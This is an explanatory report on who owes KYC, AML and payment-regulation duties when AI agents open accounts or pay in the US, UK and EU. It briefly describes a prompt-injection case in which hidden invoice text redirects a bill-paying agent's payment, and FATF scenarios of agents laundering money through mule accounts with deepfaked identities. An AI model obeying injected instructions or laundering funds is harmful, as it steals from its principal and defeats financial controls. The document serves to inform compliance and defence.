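# Due Diligence by AI Agents: Checking Counterparties and Documents, and Who Owes KYC and AML Duties

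## What do due diligence, KYC and AML rules require?

Due diligence is the checking a person or company does before and during a dealing to establish who the other side is and whether what it says is true. A buyer who looks up a supplier in the company register before paying a deposit is doing due diligence as a precaution, whereas a bank that asks a new customer for a passport is doing it because the law requires it.

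KYC (know your customer) rules require a bank to identify its customers, verify their identity and understand their business. They are part of AML (anti-money laundering) law, the wider body of rules against disguising criminal money. Lawmakers wrote these rules with people and companies in mind, and an AI agent is neither. An AI agent is software that runs on an AI model and carries out multi-step tasks, such as making payments or entering contracts, with little human involvement.

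### Why private firms have to do the checking

Crimes such as drug dealing and fraud produce money that can be traced back to the crime. Money laundering hides that link by moving the money through accounts, companies and purchases until it looks like ordinary income. Most routes pass through a bank, a money transmitter or another firm that handles money or other assets for the public. That firm can see who opened the account and what went through it, while the police can't, at least until they know where to look. Legislatures therefore made these firms identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious activity to the authorities, largely at the firms' own expense.

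US AML rules began with the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. FinCEN (2026), the Treasury bureau that administers the act, traces their history in a proposed rule of April 2026. A 1992 statute let the Treasury set minimum standards for a firm's AML programme: internal policies and controls, a compliance officer, staff training and an independent audit. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 made these programmes compulsory and added requirements to identify customers. Customer due diligence came later, and some people in the field call it the programme's "fifth pillar". The Treasury Secretary has complained that supervisors too often showed a "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation". In response, the April proposal would steer firms' effort towards higher-risk customers.

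The international template is FATF (2012), the Recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body. They extend due diligence beyond finance to some other businesses and professions, including casinos, estate agents, lawyers and accountants. They have no legal force of their own, so each country writes them into its law. The UK did so mainly in its Money Laundering Regulations 2017. The EU adopted a single regulation in 2024, most of which applies from July 2027.

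### The four parts of customer due diligence

*Crypto Asset Wallet Due Diligence in the Era of AI* (Lazard, Favaedi and Gerken, 2026) summarises FinCEN's customer due diligence rule as four obligations. UK and EU law impose much the same obligations.

The firm must identify the customer and verify the customer's identity. Identifying means collecting details, which for a person typically include a name, date of birth, address and official identification number. Verifying means checking those details against an independent source, such as a passport or a company register.

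A firm learns little from a corporate customer's name and registration number, because anyone can set up a shell company. It must therefore also identify the beneficial owner, the person behind the company. Springlex's *Article 25 Additional information on the customer and the beneficial owners*, an unofficial copy of a draft EU rule, gives the EU definition of a beneficial owner as "any natural person who ultimately owns or controls a legal entity" or a trust. The definition includes control because someone can run a company without owning shares in it. Launderers hide their ownership or control by putting relatives or paid stand-ins on the paperwork, and FATF has added definitions of "nominator" and "nominee shareholder or director" to its standards to address this.

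The next step is to establish the purpose of the relationship. A bank might ask a new business customer what it sells, how many payments it expects to make each month, how large they will be and which countries they will go to. The bank uses the answers to build a risk profile, which in effect describes the customer's normal activity.

The firm monitors a customer's transactions by comparing them with the profile. Suppose a florist's account usually receives card payments and pays a few growers. If forty transfers from strangers arrive one night and the money leaves by morning, the bank has a reason to investigate. The firm must also keep its information on the customer current, which can mean asking again when the business changes owners or starts a different trade.

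Firms vary how strictly they apply these four parts. Where they see more risk, they do "enhanced due diligence", for example by asking where a customer's money came from or requiring a senior manager's approval. Lazard and colleagues, who advise financial firms, propose adding triggers for this that older procedures lack, including transactions that AI tools initiate.

### Suspicion and sanctions

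When monitoring finds something the firm cannot explain, the firm files a suspicious activity report (SAR), which goes to FinCEN in the US and the National Crime Agency in the UK. The firm does not have to prove a crime or even identify which crime it suspects. A US bank must report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more, normally within 30 days of detecting the facts. The international FATF standards also cover "tipping-off", the offence of telling the customer about the report. This rule may be why a bank does not explain a stalled payment, and an agent that asks for the reason will get no better answer than its owner would.

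Sanctions screening is a separate check that compares the parties to a transaction with government lists of people, companies, ships and, in the US, crypto wallet addresses with which dealings are forbidden. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control keeps the main American list, and the UK and the EU keep their own. Matching is imprecise because one Russian or Arabic name can have several English spellings, and an innocent person can share a name with a listed one. Sanctions law also applies to far more people than KYC rules do, since it binds everyone within a country's jurisdiction, from banks to market traders. In the US and the UK, a payer can owe a civil penalty even if it didn't know whom it was paying.

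### Regulated firms and ordinary businesses

Whether a business owes KYC and AML duties depends on what it does. FinCEN lists the kinds of American firm that its AML programme rules cover:

- banks, loan or finance companies, and the housing enterprises that the government sponsors
- money services businesses, a category that takes in most crypto exchanges
- brokers and dealers in securities, mutual funds, and brokers in futures and commodities
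- insurance companies and operators of credit card systems
- casinos and card clubs
- dealers in precious metals, precious stones or jewels

FinCEN imposes the customer due diligence requirement on only some of these regulated firms. The UK's list is broader in some areas and includes accountants, estate agents and solicitors who handle property or company work. Neither list includes furniture shops, or software developers merely because they develop software.

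An ordinary business has no KYC duty. It may sell to a stranger without asking for a name, and it may pay a supplier without finding out who owns the supplier. It must still comply with sanctions, it commits a crime if it knowingly helps to launder money, and in the US it must report cash receipts of more than $10,000. If it pays a false invoice, no AML regulator will fine it for skipping a check, but it has lost the money, and whether it gets any back depends on contract and on the payment rules. Consultants' advice to "do KYC on your suppliers" is usually sound, but most businesses have no legal duty to follow it.

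### The roles an agent can play

*AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary*, a December 2026 commentary by Arzu Abbasova for the London security think tank RUSI, distinguishes agents from chatbots. A chatbot recommends a shop and leaves the purchase to the user, while an agent given a clear objective can break the task into steps, search for a supplier and complete the transaction.

Most discussion concerns agents that act for a customer. An agent's principal is the person or company it acts for, and its operator is the company that runs it as a service. For the bank, the principal remains the customer. Lazard and colleagues tell firms not to view the AI tool itself as the customer, but they also point to a new gap, since the bank has verified one party while another initiates the activity. Gordon (2026), in *Know your agent*, reports that Zhuoqun Bian, president of Ant Group's enterprise technology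 arm, raised the resulting questions at a conference in September: "Who's the agent? Who does it belong to? Who authorized it?" The payments industry has begun to call such checks "Know Your Agent", or KYA, though the phrase has no legal standing.

An agent may instead act as an intermediary, taking orders from buyers, collecting their money and passing it on to sellers. Its operator may then count as a payment business under the law, whatever the operator calls it.

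Agents also do the checking inside regulated firms, where they compare identity documents, sort through monitoring alerts and draft reports. So far, compliance departments have discussed AI mainly in this role. The legal duty stays with the firm that deploys the software. Because the same model can do all of these jobs, whose instructions it follows and whose money it moves are better guides to the law than its technical description.

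### A small business and its invoices

RUSI describes a hypothetical case in which a very small business lets an AI agent pay routine bills of less than £1,000 each. A fraudster emails the business an invoice with an instruction in hidden text to pay into a different bank account, a trick called prompt injection. The agent pays without the owner clicking on or approving anything.

In this example, the business is a limited company with one owner and a few staff, small enough to count as a "microenterprise" under UK payment rules (fewer than ten people, and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million). It subscribes to the agent from an outside operator. The agent reads the incoming mail, compares each invoice with the orders on file and instructs the bank. The owner looks only at the larger bills.

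| Who | Part in the payment | KYC and AML duties |
|---|---|---|
| The owner, through the company | Principal; the money is the company's | None, unless the company's own trade is a regulated one |
| The operator | Runs the agent | Depends on the service, above all on whether it holds money or initiates payments |
| The company's bank | Sends the money | Yes; its customer is the company, and the owner is the beneficial owner |
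| The supplier | Counterparty (the other side of the deal); sends the invoice | None, with the same exception |
| The supplier's bank | Receives the money | Yes; its customer is the supplier |

Each bank must do due diligence on its own customer, but not on the other bank's. KYC rules don't require anyone in the table to find out whether the invoice is genuine. That is the company's job, which it has handed to the agent. When the fraud succeeds, another bank is also involved, the one that opened an account for the fraudster. Either its KYC checks failed or the fraudster used a convincing false identity.

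The £1,000 limit caps the loss on each invoice but not the number of invoices, so a fraudster who has found a way to get invoices paid can send ten for £950 each. The company's bank might notice the pattern if such payments don't match its profile of the company.

### How much agents actually buy and pay

So far agents handle a very small part of commerce. Stripe, a payment processor whose digital wallet connects to AI assistants, recorded $20 million in orders that agents placed between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026, according to New York Times reporting cited in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same period in 2025. If that total did not fall in 2026, agents' orders made up at most 0.05% of the 2026 total.

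Card networks also report little agent activity. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reports that Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its latest financial year and did not disclose how many came from agents. Its chief executive, Ryan McInerney, told analysts in October that even over the next four quarters "it all remains very small". In July, Mastercard cited research estimating that agents accounted for 0.4% of global e-commerce transactions by number and 0.2% by value. In September, McInerney said that consumers use AI to shop but do not yet give agents control of payments, according to PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026). Visa expects automatic invoice payments between businesses to be among the first uses to gain commercial traction, so the small company above may prove more typical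 than a consumer shopping through an agent.

Retailers' statements fit these numbers. According to Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, Target's chief executive told analysts in November that agents were behind only a small amount of sales, and the head of Kohl's also called agentic commerce small. At the British department store John Lewis, agents' share of searches rose from 0.3% to 2.5% in a year, though searches don't always lead to sales. Agents' unreliability may partly explain the low sales. Visa sent 22 personal agents on 15 shopping trips each, for a television, a laptop or a hair appliance, and only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion.

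*Agentic BFCM* (2026), a data page from the fraud-prevention company Forter, reports that agents placed 197 times as many orders on its network between 26 and 30 November as in the 2025 peak season. Forter doesn't give agents' share of all orders, and a multiple that large mostly reflects a starting point near zero. More than half of the agents' orders in the last week of November came from Muse, an assistant that Meta introduced only in September. Forter's average agent order was $218, against $98 for direct purchases, whereas the research that Mastercard cited implies that agents' purchases are about half the usual size. The two sources cover different shops and different months, and the figures for the whole market are only estimates.

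Some larger published figures do not measure purchases that AI agents make today. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports a 91% rise in AI traffic to American shopping sites, but it counts people who click a link in an AI service and then do their own buying. McKinsey's estimate that agents could orchestrate up to $5 trillion of consumer spending by 2030 is a forecast, and other analysts expect a tiny fraction of that.

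The counts may also miss some agents. Forter found that in the week of 23 November, agents placed 80% of their orders through shops' ordinary web pages, filling in the forms as a human shopper would, up from 15% in early September. A shop without special detection tools can easily record such an order as a human's, so the published shares are probably somewhat low.

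## Who is the customer when an AI agent opens an account or pays?

When an AI agent opens an account or sends a payment, the customer is the person or company it acts for. The agent can't be the customer because it is not a legal person in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union. It cannot own money or make a contract in its own right, and no court can fine it. Treating the person or company as the customer works well when a regulated firm holds the money. It helps much less when the agent holds the money, because there may be no firm with a duty to check who the customer is.

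### The legal definition of a customer

The American definition is the most explicit. A bank's customer is a "person" that opens a new account, and FinCEN defines "person" to include individuals, corporations, partnerships and "all entities cognizable as legal personalities". FinCEN's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), a rule proposed in June with four other federal agencies, uses the same definitions. It would extend bank-style customer identification to companies that issue stablecoins (crypto-assets meant to keep a fixed value against a currency, usually the dollar). No American statute makes software a legal person, and Idaho and Utah have passed laws that rule it out.

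Under one clause, if someone opens an account for an entity that is not a legal person, "such as a civic club", the customer is the individual who opens it. Even if an AI agent counted as such an entity, the bank's customer would still be the person who opened the account.

The details that a firm must collect also suggest that the customer is the person or company behind the agent, because an agent filling in the application form can only give someone else's details. FinCEN would require a name, a date of birth or formation, a physical address and an identification number, which for Americans is their taxpayer number. Post office boxes and virtual offices don't count as physical addresses.

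The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, most of which applies from July 2027, specifies what a firm must collect from individuals, legal entities, trustees and other organisations with legal capacity. Software is in none of these groups. The UK's Money Laundering Regulations 2017 apply due diligence requirements to a "customer", but who can be one depends on the general law.

If a person claims to act for a customer, British and EU law also require the firm to confirm that person's authority and verify their identity. American banks have no matching general duty, because their identification rules don't treat someone with signing authority over an account as a customer. An AI agent is not a "person" under the British and EU duty, but its operator usually is, because it is a company. A bank could therefore reasonably decide that the operator is the representative it has to check, though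 the legislation doesn't settle this. A bank that wants to know which agent is giving the instructions will need some technical credential.

### The ownership and control tests

When the customer is a company, the firm must also identify its beneficial owners, and all three legal systems use two tests to do so.

Under the ownership test, a person is a beneficial owner if they hold 25% or more of a company in the US or the EU, or more than 25% in the UK. Stakes held through other companies count too, and the EU regulation calculates them by multiplying the stakes along the chain. Suppose Ana owns half of a holding company, which owns 60% of a business that buys supplies through agents. Her indirect stake is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%, so she is a beneficial owner of the business. Sometimes nobody meets the threshold, as in a company with ten equal shareholders, who each own 10%.

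The control test covers people who run a company without owning much of it. An American bank must name one individual with "significant responsibility to control, manage, or direct" the company, typically its chief executive. The UK regulations refer to any individual who exercises ultimate control over the management. The EU regulation lists several forms of control, including a majority of the votes and the power to appoint or remove most of the board, and also counts informal influence. If a British or European firm exhausts every means of finding a beneficial owner without success, it must identify the company's senior managers instead and record that it did so.

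Both tests end with a human because companies can own one another indefinitely, and a launderer can dissolve any of them. A human can be questioned, sanctioned or imprisoned. If the search could stop at software, a launderer could keep their name out of the bank's records simply by appointing an agent as "manager". As the law stands, putting an agent in charge of purchasing does not change a company's beneficial owners.

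### The American changes of 2026

Two changes this year reduced how often American companies have to name their owners. Burlingham (2026), in *FinCEN Issues Exceptive Relief Order On Beneficial Ownership Verification Requirements*, summarises the first, an order of 13 February. Under a 2016 rule, banks and certain other firms had to identify and verify a company's beneficial owners each time it opened an account. They now have to do so on three occasions:

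- when the company opens its first account with the firm
- when the firm learns facts that reasonably cast doubt on what it was told before
- when the firm's own risk procedures call for it

This sensibly saves work for a business that uses agents. A company might give each of twenty agents a separate account, so that a compromised agent can lose only the money in its own. The company's bank no longer has to check the same owners twenty times. However, the bank has fewer fixed occasions to discover that the owners have changed, although its ongoing monitoring duties still apply.

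The second change is an August FinCEN rule that exempts companies formed in the US from reporting their beneficial owners to FinCEN under the Corporate Transparency Act. FinCEN had already exempted them provisionally in March 2025. Banks must still ask their corporate customers who owns them, but they have no federal register of American companies' owners to check the answers against. Britain, by contrast, has a public register of the people who control companies, and since November 2025 it has required new directors and controllers to verify their identity. An American shell company that runs AI agents and has no bank will usually not disclose its owners to anyone.

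### Four ways an agent can reach money

The duty to identify someone depends on where the money sits.

| Arrangement | Who must identify whom | What nobody has to ask |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses its owner's bank account | The bank identifies the owner or, for a company, the company and its beneficial owners | Whether software operates the account |
| The agent has a sub-account at a payment company | The payment company identifies its account holder, which may be the principal or the operator | In some American arrangements, who the principals are |
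| The agent holds a self-custody wallet | Exchanges and issuers identify people who deal with them directly | Who controls the wallet, while money moves between wallets |
| Software runs the company | Any bank that the company approaches must find a human who controls it | Who controls the company, if it never needs a bank |

In the first and simplest arrangement, a small company that is already the bank's customer lets an agent pay its routine bills. Adding the agent creates no new customer or account. No KYC rule obliges the company to tell the bank that software now sends the payments, though the account terms may. The bank has good reason to want to know, because its understanding of the company's normal activity is out of date from the day the agent starts.

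When an agent opens an account, the principal is still the customer, and the firm must be sure that the principal exists and wants the account. FinCEN's proposal would require stablecoin issuers to have procedures for customers who open accounts without appearing in person, as banks already must. Issuers would also have to give prospective customers a notice they can view before opening an account, stating that the issuer is asking for information to verify their identity. The notice provision does not address cases where only software reads the notice.

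### Sub-accounts at payment companies

A payment company can give an agent its own balance or card number inside a larger account, which limits what the agent can spend. If the principal holds the larger account, the principal is the customer, as at a bank. The difficulty comes when the operator holds one account and divides it among the agents of hundreds of principals. The operator is then the payment company's direct customer, and the principals may appear only in the operator's records.

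Under American bank regulators' 2016 guidance on prepaid cards, a cardholder who can reload the card or draw credit on it is the issuing bank's customer, even if the money sits in a pooled account. By that reasoning, a principal who can top up an agent's balance at a bank would also be the bank's customer.

But the guidance concerns banks, and many payment companies are money transmitters. FinCEN notes that money transmitters, unlike banks, do not have to run a customer identification programme. They must still have procedures for verifying customers, and for transfers over $3,000 they must collect identifying details such as a name and address. An agent that makes $40 purchases from a sub-account may therefore face much lighter checks than one that uses a bank account.

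The EU regulation leaves less room for this. A firm must identify the people for whose benefit its customer makes a transaction. When a virtual account number redirects payments to a main account, the institution that holds the main account must be able to obtain the identity of the virtual number's user within five working days. In any of these jurisdictions, the operator may itself be a regulated firm, and it must then identify its principals.

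### Wallets that the agent controls

An AI agent can create a self-custody wallet in under a second without dealing with any firm. Software generates a private key, which works like a password, and derives from it a public address that can receive money. Anyone who has the key can spend the money at that address.

*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research on agents that trade and pay, defines an autonomous financial agent partly by its freedom to transact without a human approving each payment. One example is OpenClaw, an open-source framework in which the AI model can control private keys directly. The definition also covers agents that use ordinary accounts or borrowed card credentials, for which a regulated firm has identified somebody. Only an agent whose keys no firm holds falls outside the identification rules.

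Even then, the money usually passes through a regulated firm. The principal probably bought the stablecoins from an exchange, which must identify its customers, and someone may eventually exchange them for dollars. According to PYMNTS's *Stablecoin KYC Debate Moves to Exchanges and Wallets* (2026), a stablecoin may pass through several wallets and intermediaries in between. If one agent pays another for data, and the second pays a third for computing time, there may be no firm in the chain with a duty to identify any of the principals, though sanctions law still binds them all.

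### The proposed identification rule for stablecoin issuers

The GENIUS Act of 2025 treats licensed stablecoin issuers as financial institutions and requires them to identify their account holders. The proposed rule under the Act would define an account as a "formal relationship" between the issuer and a customer. Buying stablecoins directly from the issuer or redeeming them with it can create that relationship, but merely holding them does not. A transfer that reaches the issuer only through its smart contract (the program on the blockchain that records who holds what) would not make anyone a customer. FinCEN's examples of such "secondary market" activity include paying a shop from a self-hosted wallet, which is how an agent with its own keys pays.

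This leaves out nearly all users of payment stablecoins. FinCEN estimates that there are hundreds of millions of them and expects no more than 300,000 to be direct customers of licensed issuers. The agencies argue that issuers would find it "nearly impossible" to identify every holder, and that requiring them to do so might cripple the industry.

The Crypto Council for Innovation (2026), a trade group whose members include issuers, agrees, arguing that a blockchain transfer has no intermediate step at which an issuer could identify anyone. Newton (2026), the chief executive of the identity-checking company Netki, counters that an issuer can build checks into the token's contract that run during each transfer, with holders presenting a reusable digital credential.

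Both have money at stake, since issuers would pay for the checks and Netki sells them, as Newton acknowledges. On the narrow technical question, Newton seems to be right, because issuers already use these contracts to permit or block transfers. But blocking an address doesn't identify its owner, and Newton concedes that access to credentials varies by state, age, immigration status and access to devices. Requiring credentials now would shut out many honest users.

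Two bank groups, the Bank Policy Institute and The Clearing House, want identification duties to extend to the exchanges and platforms that handle secondary trading, according to Stablecoin Insider's *Big Banks Ask FinCEN to Push Stablecoin Identity Rules Past the Issuer*. This would cover more people who hold stablecoins through an exchange. It would do little about an agent that keeps its own keys and pays another wallet directly, because no exchange takes part in that payment.

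Another dispute concerns people who redeem stablecoins once and never return. For example, an agent might earn stablecoins by selling data, and its principal might then ask the issuer for dollars. The agencies think this redemption could make the principal a customer and asked for comments. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2026) compares such a person to someone cashing a cashier's check and argues against full identification, but accepts that suspicious activity reports, sanctions screening and the record-keeping rules for larger transfers should still apply. The Crypto Council for Innovation would allow fuller checks when a redemption is large, frequent or otherwise risky. That seems the better rule for agents, since a single redemption can combine the proceeds of thousands of small sales.

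The rule is not final. Comments closed on 21 August, and Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), a law firm, expects a final version in 2027, with compliance due 12 months later. A companion proposal on issuers' wider AML and sanctions programmes is also pending. Covington (2026), another law firm, reports that it had drawn nearly ninety comments when its comment period closed on 9 June. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a banking regulator, completed its main stablecoin rule in October. That rule takes effect with the GENIUS Act on 18 January 2027 but leaves AML and sanctions to a separate rulemaking, according to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026). On this timetable, issuers will not have to follow the new identification rule until 2028, though they already have the lighter duties of money transmitters.

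AI agents have played almost no part in the debate. The definitions in the proposed rule and its eight questions for the public don't mention them. Neither do the Crypto Council's letter, Netki's eight recommendations or Andreessen Horowitz's arguments about who should count as a customer. Without having discussed agents, the agencies are about to decide that most agents with their own wallets have no identified customer behind them.

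### Companies that software runs

An American limited liability company (LLC) can adopt an operating agreement that lets software make all its decisions. The operating agreement is the private contract that governs the company. This arrangement changes little for a bank as long as the company still has an owner. The owner meets the ownership test, and the person who can rewrite or switch off the software most likely meets the control test.

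In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, described how a program might control a company that has no owners. A person forms an LLC as its only member (owner), adopts an operating agreement that requires the company to follow the program's decisions, and then withdraws. If the company survives the withdrawal, it is a legal person with no members, and it can own property and make contracts as the program directs.

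The main dispute is whether an LLC can survive without members. A uniform act that many states have followed dissolves an LLC after 90 days without members, but Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can override. Matthew Scherer, in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), replied that Bayern misreads the statutes and that courts would be unlikely to agree. Lynn LoPucki, in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), disagreed with Scherer and argued that many other types of company would also allow the arrangement. LoPucki expected companies set up this way to do best in crime, and warned that American governments can't tell who controls the companies they charter. The August exemption makes that warning harder to dismiss. The plan faces an obstacle in Britain, where the Companies Act requires every company to have at least one human director.

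Suppose Bayern is right and the memberless company is a valid legal person. If it applies for an account at an American bank, the bank will find no owner under the ownership test, which the rules allow. But the control test requires the bank to name one individual, and there is none, so the bank cannot complete its checks. The British and European alternative of naming senior managers fails in the same way. A bank that follows the rules should therefore not take the company as a customer.

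The company could get around this in two ways. First, the founder could open the account and then withdraw. The bank's file would name someone who has left. Since the February order, the bank has to check again only if it learns of a reason for doubt or its own procedures call for a review. A European bank would have to check again by a fixed date, because the EU regulation requires firms to update customer information at least every five years, and every year for high-risk customers. Second, the company could keep its money in a self-custody wallet instead of a bank. No firm would then ask who controls the company, and because it is American, it would not have to tell FinCEN either.

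### Monitoring a customer that pays at machine speed

Firms have traditionally had some time to monitor a customer's payments. As Newton explains, a card payment settles a day or more after the shop gets authorisation, some bank transfers can be returned after they arrive, and a share trade settles the next day. Compliance staff use these gaps to investigate alerts and stop payments. A stablecoin transfer has no gap, because the transfer is itself the settlement. Instant bank payments have no gap either, so their operators moved the checks ahead of the release of funds.

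An agent also removes the time a person takes to decide on each payment. A hacked agent could empty an account through hundreds of instant payments before an analyst opened the first alert. Firms whose customers use agents therefore need automatic controls that work before the money leaves, such as an hourly limit on total payments and a hold on payments to new recipients. American law does not set a speed for monitoring, and a bank can meet its 30-day deadline for reporting suspicious activity and still be far too late to stop the loss.

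Firms also have to rethink what they treat as suspicious. FATF's *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes*, a 2025 study of emerging risks, lists warning signs that national financial intelligence units use to detect fraud with deepfakes (faked video, images or audio). They include several parties using the same device, internet addresses that don't match the customer's profile, and rapid payments to newly opened accounts. A legitimate agent could show all three. Its operator may run thousands of agents from the same servers, in a country where few of the principals live, and a new supplier it pays may well have a new account.

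The best remedy is probably to ask the customer about the agent at the start. The bank could record that the agent buys data for the business at any hour, in payments of less than a dollar, from up to fifty suppliers. It could then flag a $900 payment to an unfamiliar recipient without also flagging a thousand tiny payments at three in the morning. The bank needs to update the record when the business changes its agent or gives it new powers. Newton complains that the stablecoin proposal ties verification to account opening without explaining how to renew it.

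### FATF's laundering scenarios

The same speed is useful to criminals. FATF describes four scenarios in which AI helps to launder money or evade sanctions, and in two of them agents carry out much of the laundering or evasion.

In one, a professional launderer builds a set of agents that deposit funds, gamble online and make small purchases. The agents move the money through a series of accounts in tiny transactions, timed for when detection is least likely. Some of the accounts may use stolen or invented identities. In the other, the software recruits and manages "mules", people who let criminals use their bank accounts. Agents spread payments over hundreds of these accounts and launder millions of dollars a month through gambling and gaming sites. The launderers use deepfakes to pass identity checks.

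In the remaining scenarios, AI helps with preparation. AI systems produce false invoices to make a chain of transfers look like trade, or an AI adviser searches laws and company registers to find the jurisdictions where sanctions are easiest to evade.

FATF says several of its scenarios draw on real cases, but it doesn't say which ones or name any prosecution. The scenarios are good evidence of what worries investigators, but they offer little evidence of how often any of this happens. FATF describes laundering chains that agents run with minimal human oversight as a potential risk.

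The two agent scenarios show that launderers can exploit accounts even though every account has a named customer, who may be a mule or may not exist. Criminals have split money among many accounts for decades, a practice known as "smurfing", but the labour of managing so many people and payments limited its scale. Agents greatly reduce that labour. Each bank sees only its own few accounts in the chain, and each may look ordinary, so FATF's suggestions include analysing networks of accounts and sharing intelligence between institutions.

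### Are many small payments illegal "structuring"?

Structuring is the US offence of arranging transactions to evade a reporting or record-keeping requirement. The best-known requirement is that banks report cash transactions of more than $10,000, which a typical offender tries to evade by depositing $9,500 in cash on Monday and again on Tuesday. Some have claimed that agents are structuring because they often make many small payments.

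The claim is wrong about the $10,000 report, which concerns "currency". FinCEN's regulations define currency as coin and paper money, which excludes card payments, bank transfers and stablecoins. An agent that spends $50,000 in ten-cent payments for data evades no currency report, because none would be due if it sent the $50,000 at once. The offence also requires a purpose of evasion, which a business doesn't have if it pays per request because its supplier charges per request.

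Other thresholds, however, do apply to electronic money. The structuring statute also prohibits evading certain record-keeping rules, including the duty to record details of transfers over $3,000. A principal who tells an agent to split a $12,000 transfer into five so that a money transmitter won't collect those details risks committing the offence even though no cash is involved. FinCEN proposed sharply lowering the threshold for cross-border transfers and applying the requirements to crypto, but it withdrew the six-year-old proposal in November, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*.

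In 2021 Congress amended the tax code so that digital assets count as cash when businesses report receipts of more than $10,000, but in 2024 the Internal Revenue Service told businesses not to count them until it had issued regulations. Once the change takes effect, splitting a large crypto payment to avoid the report could also be an offence.

Under EU law, a firm that deals with an occasional customer must treat linked transactions as one when it decides whether the customer has crossed a due diligence threshold. Splitting a payment therefore does not keep the customer below the threshold if the firm spots the link. In all three jurisdictions, moving criminal money to hide its origin is money laundering, however small each payment is.

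Banks look for smurfing by searching for many small payments that add up to a large sum, and the $5,000 threshold for American suspicious activity reports applies to their combined value. An honest business whose AI agent makes many small payments may therefore be reported, even though the payments are lawful, if the bank doesn't know that it uses an agent.

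## When does the company behind an agent become a regulated intermediary?

The company behind an agent owes KYC and AML duties of its own if it takes control of its customers' money. In the UK and the EU, it can also owe them for sending payment instructions to its customers' banks, even if it never controls the money. Whether it owes these duties doesn't depend on how autonomous the software is. A company can be a money transmitter because it runs a ten-line script that forwards customers' deposits. The companies and developers who built a highly capable agent may all be unregulated if the agent spends its owner's money from its owner's wallet.

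Most of the duties fall on operators. The main legal dispute is over when a developer, the person or company that wrote the software, has done enough to share those duties.

### Money transmission in the United States

Under FinCEN's regulations, a money transmitter is a business that accepts money, or value that substitutes for money, from one person and transmits it to another person or place by any means. It must register with FinCEN, run an AML programme, keep records and report suspicious activity. Nearly every state also requires its own licence. Fenwick's *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* lists state licensing among the unsettled questions for agents.

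Under the regulations, an operator is not a money transmitter if it only provides communication or network access services that a money transmitter uses, or if it moves money only as an integral part of selling something else. Payment processors are also exempt when they help people pay for goods or services, but FinCEN reads this exemption to require a formal agreement with at least the seller and a clearing system that admits only regulated financial institutions. Card networks meet the second condition, but public blockchains do not, because anyone can join them.

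For crypto, FinCEN's 2019 guidance deals with companies that stand between an owner and the owner's money. It states that their treatment does not depend on technology, and gives four factors:

- who owns the value
- where the value is stored
- whether the owner deals directly with the payment system, such as the blockchain
- whether the intermediary has "total independent control" over the value

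An exchange that keeps customers' coins is the clearest case of a money transmitter. The customers own the coins, but the exchange stores them, takes orders and could move them without asking. Promising to act only on instructions doesn't change its status. The supplier of self-custody wallet software is not a money transmitter, because the wallet's owner holds the key and deals with the blockchain directly. The guidance also exempts a provider that only adds a second key to the owner's, because that provider can't move the money alone. An operator could use a second key to enforce a spending limit on an agent without becoming regulated.

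The factors work less well when control is partial. Suppose a user gives an operator's agent a key that can spend up to $100 a day, and the user can cancel the key at any time. The operator can move up to $100 a day without asking, but it can't touch the rest of the user's money. Its control is not "total", which suggests that it is not a money transmitter, but its control over the $100 is "independent", which suggests that it is one for that amount. The guidance does not address such keys, which many agent wallets now use.

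FinCEN's guidance compares decentralised applications to crypto kiosks, whose owners are money transmitters even though the kiosks run automatically. When an application accepts and transmits value, the definition of a money transmitter can apply to its owners or operators. Arguing that an agent made the payment therefore does not exempt its operator.

### Payment services in the UK and the EU

The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 implemented an EU directive, so the British and European tests are still nearly the same. Both regimes regulate a list of services, and an operator is most likely to provide one of these two:

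- **Money remittance** is taking funds from a payer for the sole purpose of passing a corresponding amount to a payee, without opening an account for either.
- **Payment initiation** is sending a payment order, at a user's request, from an account that the user holds with another provider.

In the EU and UK, a payment initiation provider needs authorisation and has AML duties even though it never holds the money. The European Banking Authority considers the money-laundering risk of these providers low, partly because the bank holding the account also has AML duties. American federal law has no equivalent, since a company that only instructs a customer's bank accepts no funds. The operator of an invoice-paying agent could therefore be outside FinCEN's rules in the US but need authorisation to offer the same service in the UK.

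Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), the notes from a June meeting of lawyers and industry participants, applies this to agents. Choosing the best product for a customer is unregulated unless the product is a regulated investment, but initiating the payment is regulated. The operator must therefore be regulated or work through a regulated firm. These are participants' views and have no legal authority, but for bank transfers they fit the wording of the regulations.

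Most small operators will probably comply by working through a regulated firm. The operator's agent decides which invoice to pay, and an authorised provider sends the order to the bank. A business that writes its own agent to pay its own bills needs neither authorisation nor a regulated firm to work through, because it isn't providing a service to anyone else.

The regulations also exclude companies that provide technical support for payments and never possess the funds. But this exclusion does not cover payment initiation, so not possessing the funds is a weaker defence in London or Paris than in New York.

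### Virtual asset service providers

The international term for a regulated crypto business is virtual asset service provider, or VASP. FATF's *Targeted Report on Regulatory Challenges from Decentralised Finance (DeFi)* (2026) restates the definition. A VASP is a natural or legal person that, as a business and "for or on behalf of" someone else, does any of the following:

- exchanges crypto-assets for ordinary money
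- exchanges one crypto-asset for another
- transfers crypto-assets
- keeps or administers crypto-assets, or the means of controlling them
- provides financial services related to an issuer's offer or sale of a crypto-asset

An agent fails this test because it isn't a person. A company whose agent trades only the company's own money also fails, because it doesn't act for anyone else. An operator that holds the private keys of its customers' agents passes, regardless of what those agents do with the money.

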